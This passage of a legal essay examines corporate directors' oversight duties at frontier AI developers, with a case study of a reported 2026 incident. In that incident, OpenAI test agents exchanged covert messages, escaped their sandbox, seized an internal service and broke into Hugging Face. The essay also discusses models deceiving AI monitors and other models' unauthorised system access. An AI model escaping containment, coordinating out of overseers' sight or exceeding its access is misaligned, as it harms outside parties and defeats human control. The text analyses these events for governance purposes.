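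Industry practice is also an unreliable measure of adequacy because it can get worse. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. If adequacy only meant matching competitors, each company that relaxed its rules would make it easier for the others to justify doing the same. Under the negligence case about tugboats without radios, however, a whole industry can fall below a reasonable standard.

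Best available practice is therefore a sensible minimum, provided it includes affordable precautions that no competitor has adopted yet. Directors should also let the danger grow only as fast as the evidence of safety does. They could allow 20 researchers to use a model in an isolated system before 2,000 employees use it with internet access, and require a new written argument that it is safe to proceed at each stage. If nobody can make a convincing argument for the next stage, the model stays at its current one. This breaks much of the choice between going ahead and stopping into smaller decisions that the company can still reverse.

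This approach is limited because some steps cannot be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), for example, anyone can copy them. Training can also be dangerous before there is anything to isolate. In these cases, adequate control would sometimes require the developer to wait. Courts would be reluctant to order that under a general organisational duty, since German and Delaware law both give an informed board wide discretion over how it responds to a known risk. Outside the European Code, a duty to wait would probably need a statute.

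### Relying on AI to watch AI

More already happens inside a frontier developer than people can review. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and concerning behaviour by employees or models. Directors would then be relying on AI to detect dangers from other AI systems.

Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on information from officers, employees and competent experts. Pierluigi Matera, in *Algorithmic Oversight*, argues that directors may also rely on AI monitoring if they stay informed about it and reconsider their reliance from time to time. They need to know where the company uses the software and why it matters, but not how it works. He recommends that boards make a particular manager responsible for the system, receive regular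 reports, review its performance periodically and have a channel for reporting anomalies.

A monitor that misses a danger does not by itself make directors liable, because they cannot consciously ignore a warning they never received. But if they learn that the monitor may be failing and do nothing, a court could infer bad faith. Matera's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives examples of signs that a monitor is failing, such as a falling number of alerts or a conflict between its results and whistleblower complaints. On his account, the legal standard stays the same but the evidence changes. Both the plaintiff and the directors' lawyers would look for performance reviews and minutes that discuss the monitor's weaknesses.

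Matera's account fits Delaware law well, but he is writing about companies that use AI to detect fraud, cyberattacks and breaches of regulation. A frontier developer has an additional problem because the system being monitored may be able to deceive the monitor. Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence about their own safety.

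The number of alerts a monitor raises is hard to interpret. Suppose it usually raises 50 a month and the figure drops to 10. The models may be behaving better, or they may have become better at hiding violations. The company can investigate by planting 100 harmless violations each month without telling the people who run the monitor. The drop is encouraging if the monitor still catches 90 of them, but if it catches only 40, the monitor is failing. Even a good result would not prove that the monitor can catch violations subtler than the planted ones.

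A second monitor helps most if it differs from the first, because two copies of the same model may miss the same things. A demanding board would also want some checks that do not depend on AI judgement, such as physical limits on network connections and people who read a random sample of the logs. Delaware law would not normally require such checks, but directors who had read a report that the company's monitor and its main model shared a weakness would need to respond in some way.

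### What would satisfy Delaware, and what would satisfy an engineer

The table compares two risk structures. The first is modest but would probably protect directors from an oversight claim, because a Delaware judge would ask about their good faith. The second might satisfy an engineer, who would ask whether it would prevent an accident.

| Situation | Probably enough for Delaware | What an engineer would want |
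|---|---|---|
| The board follows the risk | A committee meets every quarter and discusses management's report | Members with technical knowledge see full results and question the testers alone |
| A new model is ready for internal use | Managers tell the committee which tests they ran | Outsiders finish testing before broad use begins |
| A result crosses a threshold | Managers report it and present a plan | Access narrows automatically until the committee decides |
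| The head of safety objects to a release | The objection reaches the board, which considers it | The release waits until someone resolves the objection with evidence |
| A control fails twice | Managers are working on it and the directors know | Work that depends on it stops until an independent test shows that the repair works |
| Nobody has reported a problem for six months | The directors have no warning to answer | Auditors plant problems to see whether anyone reports them |
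| The safety team asks for more computing power | The board refuses after a genuine discussion | The company runs the planned tests or delays the model |

The modest structure still has to include a way of checking compliance with the AI statutes. Beyond that, it could consist of a small committee, a competent head of safety and four candid meetings a year. A board with this structure would be much better informed than Blue Bell's, and it might hear about a dangerous model in time to act. But the directors could also hear the warning, accept an optimistic plan and release the model, with little risk of personal liability.

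Italian and German courts could require more. Under the Court of Cassation's proportionality test, a judge could ask why a company that spent billions on training had no independent check on its tests. Under the Munich court's reasoning in the Siemens case, it would be hard to excuse leaving a control unchanged after it had failed twice. But neither court has examined a system for containing an AI model, and both would need expert witnesses to explain what a better system would look like.

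Under the engineer's version, automatic restrictions would sometimes stop harmless work, and outside testing could delay a release by weeks while competitors went ahead. A company could also satisfy every entry in the right-hand column and still have an accident of a kind nobody had imagined. A board could reasonably start with the measures that burden the company least for the protection they give, such as automatic limits on access and planted problems, before reserving a large share of its computing power for safety tests.

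## How would these tests apply to OpenAI's containment failure of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. OpenAI's staff had noticed related problems since late May. On the facts now public, a Delaware claim against OpenAI's directors would probably fail, but an Italian or German court would have good reason to find OpenAI's risk structures inadequate. These are predictions, since no court has ruled on the matter, and OpenAI's board records could overturn them.

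### What happened, and who noticed

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Most of the agents' intrusion came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. The table combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with the technical report OpenAI published the same day, 26 August.

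| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Began leaving each other messages and reached the internet without permission | A team noticed some of this in late May |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal service | Traced an alert to the test; on-call staff advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found the takeover, took the service offline, closed the known gaps and resumed testing on 7 July |
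| 8–13 July | Got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice the break-in |
| 16–17 July | Were still working their way into OpenAI's own network | Learned that Hugging Face had announced an attack, and contacted it as a customer |
| 19–21 July | Took administrator control of a group of research computers | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests, found the connection on 20 July and disclosed it on 21 July |

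Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. The Record reports that it notified law enforcement of the attack before it knew who was responsible. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part and that Hugging Face found they had gained access to five customer datasets.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, which is more favourable to the company, its own alarm exposed the agents' activity inside its network, and it then linked that activity to the attack by comparing stolen credentials with Hugging Face. On either account, the break-in had been over for about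 a week before anyone at OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

The responders to the June alert had already worked out that the agents were using an internal service as a message board. Yet OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the larger incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The company had the information but failed to get it to the people deciding whether testing could resume.

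OpenAI announced its remedies in August. It now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models during any training or test in which they use tools. It is building more isolated test environments and setting clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

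### What is known about the board

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. According to Not For Private Gain, he also said that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. The testimony is good evidence that the committee takes an active part in release decisions. But a jury rejected Elon Musk's lawsuit in May (The Sacramento Bee, 2026), so the testimony cannot cover how the committee handled the warnings of June and July.

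In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that it was regularly briefing the committee on the new controls and that the committee was overseeing the review. It is not publicly known whether the committee had heard of any of the earlier warnings, or whether the operating company's board had discussed them. OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general requires it to publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, with the first due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked the company to explain in that report how the committee had learned of safety incidents.

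Some warnings reached senior management. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* report about two employees who emailed top executives because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said no extra security followed. The extract does not name the executives or say whether they told the board.

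### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI had a sound reason to run these tests with reduced safeguards. A developer cannot know which safeguards a model needs without testing its hacking ability, and a test with every safeguard on will underestimate what the model could do for someone who removed them. OpenAI had isolated the test environment and checked the isolation, and the agents got out through previously unknown software flaws.

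OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. A few odd messages between agents in May might reasonably have looked like a curiosity. Staff found the takeover on 5 July and shut the service down the same day. They also revoked the agents' credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw. OpenAI announced its involvement a day after discovering it. It later stopped all work on the research model and delayed its largest planned training run, at what it calls significant cost. The incident did not affect its customers' data, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

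Other developers have had similar problems. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI responded to the suit by saying that the state is targeting a problem faced by "every major AI lab". Not For Private Gain reports that Anthropic and Meta models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after they were accidentally left outside an isolated environment. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, a suit by advocacy groups against five developers, cites a press report that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

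This defence explains the escape better than the delay in noticing it. OpenAI already had software that read its models' reasoning and flagged dangerous behaviour. The software covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. The reason for removing other safeguards does not apply to this software, because a program that only monitors and raises an alarm would hardly change the test results.

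OpenAI estimates that the version of its monitoring in use in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. By then OpenAI had improved its monitoring techniques with the benefit of hindsight, so the July version might have done worse.

### Delaware's duty of oversight

A missing-system claim looks weak because OpenAI has a committee for this subject that has used its powers. To succeed, a shareholder would need records showing that neither the committee nor the operating company's board had any routine for hearing about dangers from internal tests. Such a gap is possible because nobody planned to release the model behind the intrusion, so a committee that mainly reviewed models before launch might never have discussed it. But the judge in the SolarWinds case saw similar gaps as a sign of carelessness rather than bad faith. Minutes showing that the directors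 had regularly considered the security of test environments would almost certainly defeat the claim.

The shareholder could add that the committee belongs to the nonprofit, while the operating company's directors owe the duty of oversight for the main business. But the overlap between the two boards would help the defendants, because in July everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Anything the committee told the nonprofit's full board therefore reached the company's directors too.

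An ignored-warning claim depends on who received the warnings. No public evidence shows that the June alert reached anyone beyond the response staff. Sam Altman, the chief executive, is also a director, but it is not known whether he received the employees' emails. Even if he did, his knowledge would not show that the rest of the board had acted in bad faith.

Suppose the directors had learned from a memo on 6 July that agents had taken over an internal service, that the same tests would restart the next day, and that nobody would be monitoring the models' reasoning. If they had let the restart go ahead without discussing it, the shareholder would have a strong case, because the warning closely matched the harm that followed. If they had also been told that staff had closed the gap, the claim would probably fail, because in the second *Boeing* case it was enough that management was working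 on the problem. OpenAI's repair kept the agents off the internet for only about a day after testing resumed, but under Delaware law that would not count against directors who honestly believed it would work.

The executives who answered the emails may be more exposed to liability, because officers owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility. A shareholder would need to show that the executives knew the tests lacked necessary monitoring and prioritized the schedule anyway. The executives could reply that they disagreed with the two employees and thought the existing controls were sufficient. If they honestly believed that, they did not act in bad faith, even if the employees turned out to be right.

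The shareholder would also need to show that the company broke the law, or persuade a judge to extend the duty to business risks. Deliberately breaking into another company's computers is a crime, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended it. California relies instead on its law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance. If the state wins, it will have shown that the company broke the law, but not that the directors knew in July that it was likely to.

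### The Italian and German tests

These legal tests would apply only to a hypothetical Italian or German company on the same facts, since OpenAI is neither. An Italian claimant would have to identify the precaution that an adequate structure should have included, and monitoring the hacking tests is an obvious candidate. OpenAI already had the monitoring technology and had recognised the danger, since it was running the hacking tests to find out how well its models could attack computers. Under the Court of Cassation's 2021 test, a judge could easily find it disproportionate to monitor ordinary coding work more closely than hacking tests.

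A claimant could also argue that it was unclear who had authority to stop a test. On 27 June, on-call staff advised continuing, although the agents had by then taken control of an internal service. OpenAI's promise of clearer rules on stopping and restarting is some evidence that the old rules were unclear. But courts should be careful with that argument, because companies would be slower to improve their controls if each improvement counted as an admission of fault.

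OpenAI's choice of words might matter more. In its blog post, which a claimant would quote, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report published the same day has "could have". Both versions add that this is clear with the benefit of hindsight, and a court would have to judge the June decision on what the staff knew at the time.

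The best evidence for the directors would be a document from before the incident in which the company compared ways of protecting its tests. It might show that computing power for monitoring was scarce, and that managers prioritised training runs because more could go wrong there. An Italian court would probably respect that choice even though it turned out badly. The court would have no business judgement to protect if nobody had considered whether to monitor the tests.

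Germany's early-detection duty fits the facts less well because it concerns threats to a company's survival, and the break-in did not come close to threatening OpenAI's. The nonprofit's stake alone was worth nearly $200 billion. California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so even 400,000 violations would cost one defendant only $1 billion. The directors could win on that point if the court looked only at this incident.

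A court could instead consider the trend over two months, in which agents went from leaving notes to taking over an internal service and then attacking another company. A more capable model could do damage that the company might not survive. The claimant would need to show that no rule required staff to tell the management board about such a trend. The claim would fail if there were a record of the board receiving and assessing the May and June findings, whatever it then decided.

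The Siemens judgment, under which a board is expected to check whether its measures work, would be a greater threat to the directors if the claimant could connect the failure to a breach of law. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet on 8 July. A German judge would want to know who had tested the repair and who had approved the restart. The directors would have a good answer if they could show that the repair had been independently tested, even if the test had missed the remaining flaws.

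### What prosecutors would ask

A prosecutor assessing OpenAI's controls as a compliance programme would start with their design. OpenAI would be in a stronger position if its risk assessment listed escape during testing and gave a reason for each safeguard the company left out, and in a weaker one if the assessment considered only released models.

The prosecutor would then ask whether the safety staff had enough authority and resources. The executives' reported reply to the two employees is the most damaging evidence, because it suggests that the launch schedule outweighed a specific safety concern, though the complete emails might show that someone investigated the concern and found it mistaken. Staffing is also disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic risk assessment team in July, but the company says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI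 preparedness team*).

Protection for people who raise concerns also matters. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the incident. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR, an outside research organisation that reviewed the incident. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI says it found a pattern of misconduct in handling information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. OpenAI's position would be stronger if written rules clearly prohibited what the three had done and it could prove that it had punished other staff for the same thing. Without that evidence, a prosecutor might suspect retaliation.

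On the test of whether the programme works in practice, OpenAI deserves some credit for its detailed account of its own failures. But it asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period starts after the May, June and 5 July warnings, so the two organisations could not judge how OpenAI had handled those warnings. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its response processes internally.

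California's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The difference may be innocent if many of the undisclosed incidents were trivial or were discovered only later. But if staff had recorded dozens of serious escapes before July, it would be hard to argue that the programme learned from its failures.

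In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. American prosecutors would give OpenAI credit for this step, but it came too late to support the British defence of adequate procedures.

### The agreements with the attorneys general

OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. They would have broken this rule if they had approved unmonitored tests, or the restart on 7 July, to protect revenue from a launch. The executives' emphasis on releasing models on time might suggest that motive, but the rule governs directors, and no public evidence shows that they made either decision. Even if they did, they could argue that the tests served the mission because OpenAI needed the results to choose safeguards.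 Minutes recording that reason would help them much more than an explanation written after the incident.

OpenAI might also argue that restarting a test is a technical matter rather than a safety and security issue, but that argument would be weak because staff had discovered two days before the restart that agents had taken over an internal service. The agreements give the committee oversight of safety practices in model development as well as deployment, so its responsibilities cover a research model that the company never planned to release.

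The agreements have a gap, though. They entitle Kolter to whatever safety information the operating company's directors receive, so OpenAI broke that term if managers told the directors about the June takeover but not Kolter. If managers told neither Kolter nor the directors, which would be the worse failure, OpenAI did not break the term. The attorneys general would then have to argue that a committee cannot oversee safety practices if nobody tells it when those practices fail.

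They could also ask whether the company gave the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needed, as the agreements require. *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI could answer by producing the committee's budget and naming its staff. Delaware's Department of Justice has served an investigative subpoena on the company (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*), so it may already be looking for such records. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher with a background in AI safety, to its board in September, making him one of two directors out of 11 who do not also sit on the company's board.

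### What every developer's board now knows

Before July, a board could say that nobody had seen a group of AI agents escape a test and attack another company. Since OpenAI's announcement, directors elsewhere cannot plausibly call that kind of accident unforeseeable. They also know that a model can harm outsiders even if its developer never releases it. They know from OpenAI's August report that agents in supposedly separate tests may cooperate, and that a repair can fail within days.

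This knowledge would matter most in Japan, where the Supreme Court asked in 2009 whether an earlier incident of the same kind should have made a fraud foreseeable. An Italian or German court could also demand a stronger risk structure once the danger was public. The effect in Delaware would be smaller, since the courts in *Citigroup* and the SolarWinds case gave little weight to public warnings about an industry. But the incident makes internal warnings easier to understand, so a director who now reads that the company's agents have been leaving each other messages would struggle to say that it seemed harmless.

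Anthropic's and Meta's directors have more specific notice if managers told them about their own companies' incidents. The danger may not be limited to the leading developers for long, since OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, suggested that any organisation ask whether it can spot an AI operating inside its network and whether it can shut the AI down fast. A developer's board should ask both questions about the company's own test environments and require a demonstration.

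Because Delaware courts require a red flag to closely match the later harm, the incident would count against OpenAI mainly if something similar happened again. The committee has received briefings on the new controls, and the company has published a rule for pausing dangerous activity within 30 minutes. If directors did nothing after learning that staff were ignoring that rule, a shareholder would have much better evidence of bad faith than anything now public about the July incident.

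## Who can enforce these duties, and do they change what boards do?

Delaware relies mainly on shareholders to enforce directors' duties, and they rarely sue until the company has lost money. A shareholder must first show that the board cannot fairly decide whether to sue, and since 2025 shareholders can get fewer company records to prove this. Attorneys general and regulators can act sooner, but mostly against the company rather than its directors. There is some evidence that the threat of a suit makes boards create committees and keep better minutes, but very little evidence that it prevents accidents.

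### Getting past the board

Under the demand rule, a shareholder must first ask the board to sue unless asking would be pointless. To decide whether it would be, Delaware judges assess each director separately. They doubt that a director can consider the request fairly if he or she gained a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacks independence from someone in either position. A shareholder who did not ask can continue the suit only if at least half the board meets one of these conditions.

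A good claim can fail because it implicates too few directors. Suppose an AI developer has nine directors, and the four on its safety committee ignored a memo about a model that had escaped its test environment. Even if the evidence against those four is excellent, the other five never saw the memo and could decide whether the company should sue. The shareholder's case would end there unless the shareholder could show that at least one of the five lacked independence from the four. Assigning safety oversight to a small expert committee is good practice, but it also makes the board harder to sue.

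In November 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a suit over The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company. Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Chancery Court's Dismissal in Trade Desk Derivative Suit* explains that the suit needed specific facts showing that directors could not exercise independent judgement, and that a founder's outsized influence was not enough on its own.

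Amendments to Delaware's company statute in March 2025 raised the barrier further for shareholders of listed companies. If the board has found a director independent under the stock exchange's rules, a shareholder now needs "substantial and particularized facts" to rebut the presumption that the director is disinterested. The Court of Chancery first applied this rule in June 2026 in *Ayers v. Foley*, a dispute over a $50 million share grant to a company's founder. According to National Law Review's *Delaware Sees First Court Challenge Under Enhanced Director Safeguards* (2026), three directors had served on other boards with the founder for fees, invested in sports teams with him and had other business dealings with him. The court thought these links too weak and dismissed the claim about the grant. It read "substantial" to mean the weight of the facts, not their number.

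The presumption matters less in an oversight case than in one about pay, because the shareholder's main argument is usually that the directors themselves face liability. It would matter in the nine-director example, where the outcome depends on whether one more director is independent. It can protect the boards of Alphabet, Meta and, since its listing in November 2026, Anthropic. OpenAI has no listed shares, so its directors have only the ordinary presumption.

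Bankruptcy removes the demand rule, since a trustee then controls the company's claims. In 2025, a claim against the directors of Teligent, a bankrupt drug maker, survived a motion to dismiss, and Jenner & Block note that the demand rule did not apply to it. If an AI catastrophe bankrupted a developer, the trustee could likewise sue its directors. Any money recovered would go to the company's creditors, who might include the victims, but it would cover only a tiny part of their losses.

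### What shareholders may read before they sue

Section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets shareholders inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Shapira (2021), in *A New Caremark Era*, credits this right with much of the revival of oversight claims, because it let shareholders prove that a board had never discussed a critical subject. Cleary Gottlieb's *Caremark Claims on the Rise Fueled by Section 220 Demands* reports that four oversight claims survived motions to dismiss in the eighteen months after *Marchand*, and that in three of them the plaintiffs had inspected records first.

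CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How "Books and Records" Rewrote the Rulebook* (2020) reports that shareholders occasionally used their inspection right to obtain directors' private emails and LinkedIn messages. The 2025 amendments limited inspection mainly to formal documents, such as minutes of board and committee meetings, the papers directors received for those meetings, and directors' independence questionnaires. The shareholder must also describe the purpose and the records with reasonable particularity. A court can order more only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that the particular records are essential.

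An OpenAI shareholder who wanted to know whether directors had heard about the agents' behaviour in June 2026 could probably still get the minutes and board papers, but normally not the emails in which two employees warned executives about monitoring. A claim that the board had no oversight system therefore survives the amendments fairly well, because the evidence for it is the lack of discussion in the minutes. A claim that directors ignored warnings is now harder to prepare, because people often send warnings by email before anyone puts them in a board paper.

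### How many shares a plaintiff needs

A shareholder needs only one share to bring an ordinary oversight claim in Delaware, but must normally have owned it when the misconduct happened. People who bought Anthropic's shares in its November 2026 offering could not sue over a failure of oversight in July.

Section 367 sets a higher bar for claims that directors of a public benefit corporation failed to balance the interests they must consider. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At an unlisted company worth $500 billion, 2% is $10 billion of stock. Anthropic's listing therefore made it far easier for shareholders to sue over its balancing duty, although the duty remains weak.

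Texas law can make the barrier much higher. Under a 2025 law, a listed Texas company may require derivative plaintiffs to hold up to 3% of its shares. Tesla, another company that Elon Musk runs, adopted the 3% maximum within days. At a company worth $1 trillion, a plaintiff would need $30 billion of stock, which only a few very large investors could own. If SpaceX's governing documents contain such a rule, its directors have little to fear from derivative suits by ordinary shareholders. Texas also requires plaintiffs to make a written demand to the board in every case, even when the directors would obviously refuse. The 2025 law also generally keeps emails and text messages out of the records that shareholders may inspect.

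### Officials and auditors who can act sooner

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have unusual power over OpenAI because a charity controls it and because the company signed agreements with them. They don't have to wait for a loss or count independent directors before investigating whether its safety committee has the information and staff it needs. They have no similar agreement with Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta. In theory, Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke any Delaware company's charter for abuse of its powers, but that is too drastic a way to make a company improve its test procedures.

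The regulators that enforce the AI statutes can fine developers, and in Europe they can restrict a model, but they do not enforce directors' duties to the company. A public body could enforce those duties, as some do in other countries. In Australia, for example, the companies regulator, ASIC, can sue directors for breach of their duty of care and ask a court to fine or disqualify them.

Shapira sees private suits as a useful counterweight to officials, who seldom hold senior individuals accountable and can come under pressure from companies. Between 2000 and 2018, for example, US drug enforcement officials sent Walmart dozens of letters criticising how it dispensed medicines. Walmart apparently ignored them and later recruited well-connected people to help it fight the cases against it. The same concern applies to AI developers, which also lobby heavily, though their shareholders may want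 the lobbying to succeed.

Italy has the best existing procedure for acting before a loss. Under article 2409, the board of statutory auditors can ask a court to intervene if it has good grounds to suspect serious irregularities. Before the 2026 reform of the Code, shareholders with 10% of the capital, or 5% in a listed company, could do so too, and the public prosecutor could act at listed companies. The court can order an inspection or replace the directors. If the auditors at an Italian AI developer found that nobody monitored its dangerous tests, they could go to court before an escape happened, but they would have to persuade a judge that the lack of monitoring was a serious irregularity rather than a debatable choice of structure.

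### Why shareholders' suits come late

Lawyers for American shareholders usually take a share of what they recover, so they earn little from a case without a loss. Outsiders also know little about a developer's controls until something goes wrong, and a shareholder who wants records must show a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing. A court asked to intervene earlier would have to predict both the accident and the board's failure to prevent it. Shareholders of Hokuriku Electric in Japan sought a similar early intervention and lost.

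Enforcing these duties only after harm occurs is tolerable when the company can pay for the harm and do better next time. After a catastrophe, there may be no solvent company to receive the damages. The threat of liability also stops growing with the danger once the harm exceeds what the directors own.

Insurance weakens the threat further. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) notes that insurers have paid to settle many oversight claims. They could not do this for the largest disasters. The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint against five AI developers cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

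Smaller incidents can partly solve the timing problem. A shareholder who held OpenAI stock in July 2026 could now cite the Hugging Face break-in to request board minutes. If the minutes recorded no reports on dangerous tests, a suit or even a public complaint might force a change before a worse accident. This works only if a smaller incident happens first and someone outside the company learns of it.

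### The suits against Alphabet and five AI developers

A derivative suit filed in November 2026 accuses Alphabet's board of ignoring warnings about AI. According to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, the suit alleges that the company misled the public and unlawfully trained its models on creative works, images and voiceprints, and that this led to a costly wave of litigation. The suit is in a federal court in California, but Delaware law governs the directors' duties.

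The case concerns copyright and biometric data rather than catastrophic risk. It fits Delaware's oversight duty well, because Alphabet would have broken existing laws if the allegations are true, and a board can hardly miss the warning when other people sue over the same conduct. A ruling for the shareholder would show that directors must monitor how their company trains its models, but would leave open whether they must also monitor dangers that no law regulates.

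The nonprofits' suit concerns catastrophe but not directors' duties. The Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* describes the suit as an attempt to block the companies from developing AI models. The nonprofits are suing under California's unfair competition law and seek an injunction. The examples in their complaint include an agent's attempt to hack a university's digital library and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database.

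Since the defendants are companies, the plaintiffs do not need to own shares or prove any director's state of mind. But California generally lets private parties sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. The plaintiffs would also have to persuade a judge that stopping an industry's main activity is a suitable remedy for unfair competition. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, it could still help shareholders by revealing documents they can no longer inspect themselves. At the start of December 2026, both suits were only weeks old and neither had produced a reported ruling.

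### What happened to the claim against Meta's directors

Facebook (now Meta) had let outsiders obtain millions of users' personal data, which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica used. Shareholders sued in 2018. They said the affair had cost the company $8 billion and wanted Mark Zuckerberg and other directors and officers to reimburse it. The trial opened in July 2025, and DLA Piper (2025) reports that the parties announced a settlement at the start of the second day, shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify.

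The $190 million payment was about 2.4% of what the shareholders had sought. The company also agreed to reform its whistleblower programme, its standards for directors' independence and its insider-trading policies. *Case Study*, by Scott+Scott, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, reports that the litigation lasted more than seven years and involved 37 depositions and over nine million pages of documents.

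That is a large recovery for an oversight claim, and the reforms might help an employee whose warning a manager would otherwise suppress. But seven years is far too slow for AI safety, because a developer could train and retire several generations of models in that time. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* reports that none of the directors had to admit wrongdoing. The settlement also left the limits of the duty undecided, so other boards learned that such a case can be expensive but not what Meta's directors should have done.

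### How often do oversight claims succeed?

Judges rejected four of the first nine motions to dismiss oversight claims in the three years after *Marchand*, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Three Lessons From Three Years of Post-‘Marchand’ Caselaw*. That survival rate is surprisingly high for a claim considered so difficult. But nine opinions is a small sample, the worst failures attract the best-prepared suits, and a claim that survives a motion to dismiss must still be proved. By 2024 the court was stressing that only extreme facts would usually show bad faith, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

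Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, examined every Delaware oversight case since the doctrine began and concluded that it has less legal force than its reputation suggests. Courts rarely impose liability, though the apparent threat of it has changed how boards work. Shiman wants this misunderstanding corrected, but it may make companies safer, since directors who overestimate their risk of liability will probably ask for more reports than the law requires. Some boards may do less once lawyers tell them how seldom directors lose and point to the 2026 *Boeing* decision.

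Shapira gives a more optimistic reason why successful claims may not become more common. Many recent cases concerned conduct in the early 2010s, before boards had learned what courts expected, and he thinks boards have since improved their oversight and documented it carefully. A falling success rate would fit that explanation, but it would fit equally well if judges had become stricter with plaintiffs, so the count of cases cannot show that companies have become safer. Boeing is a reason for caution about the optimistic view, because the safety committee its board set up after the second crash did not stop the door plug from coming off.

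### Records, reputations and the incentive not to write things down

Shapira's case for the duty doesn't depend on final judgments, because records inspections and court opinions reveal what happened inside a company. Judges also often compare the company's conduct with that of its competitors, so customers, investors and future employers can tell a rotten culture from an isolated mistake. He notes that Boeing, Facebook and Blue Bell each at first controlled how the press described their failures. A safety-minded researcher choosing between two AI developers might care a good deal about a judge's finding that one board never discussed containment.

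He made this argument before the 2025 amendments reduced the flow of documents, so it is now weaker. Reputation is also a poor restraint on a company whose customers mainly want the most capable model.

One objection is that directors will protect themselves by keeping bad news out of board papers. A head of safety could telephone the committee's chair instead of sending a memo, and the minutes could record only that the directors "discussed safety". The 2025 amendments make this more tempting because informal messages are now harder to inspect. Shapira also worries that repairs can count as evidence against directors. The court in the first *Boeing* case treated the board's creation of a safety committee after the crashes as a sign that it had lacked one before, and Walmart's promise to improve its controls later counted against its directors. A board might therefore prefer to pay a larger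 settlement rather than promise better controls.

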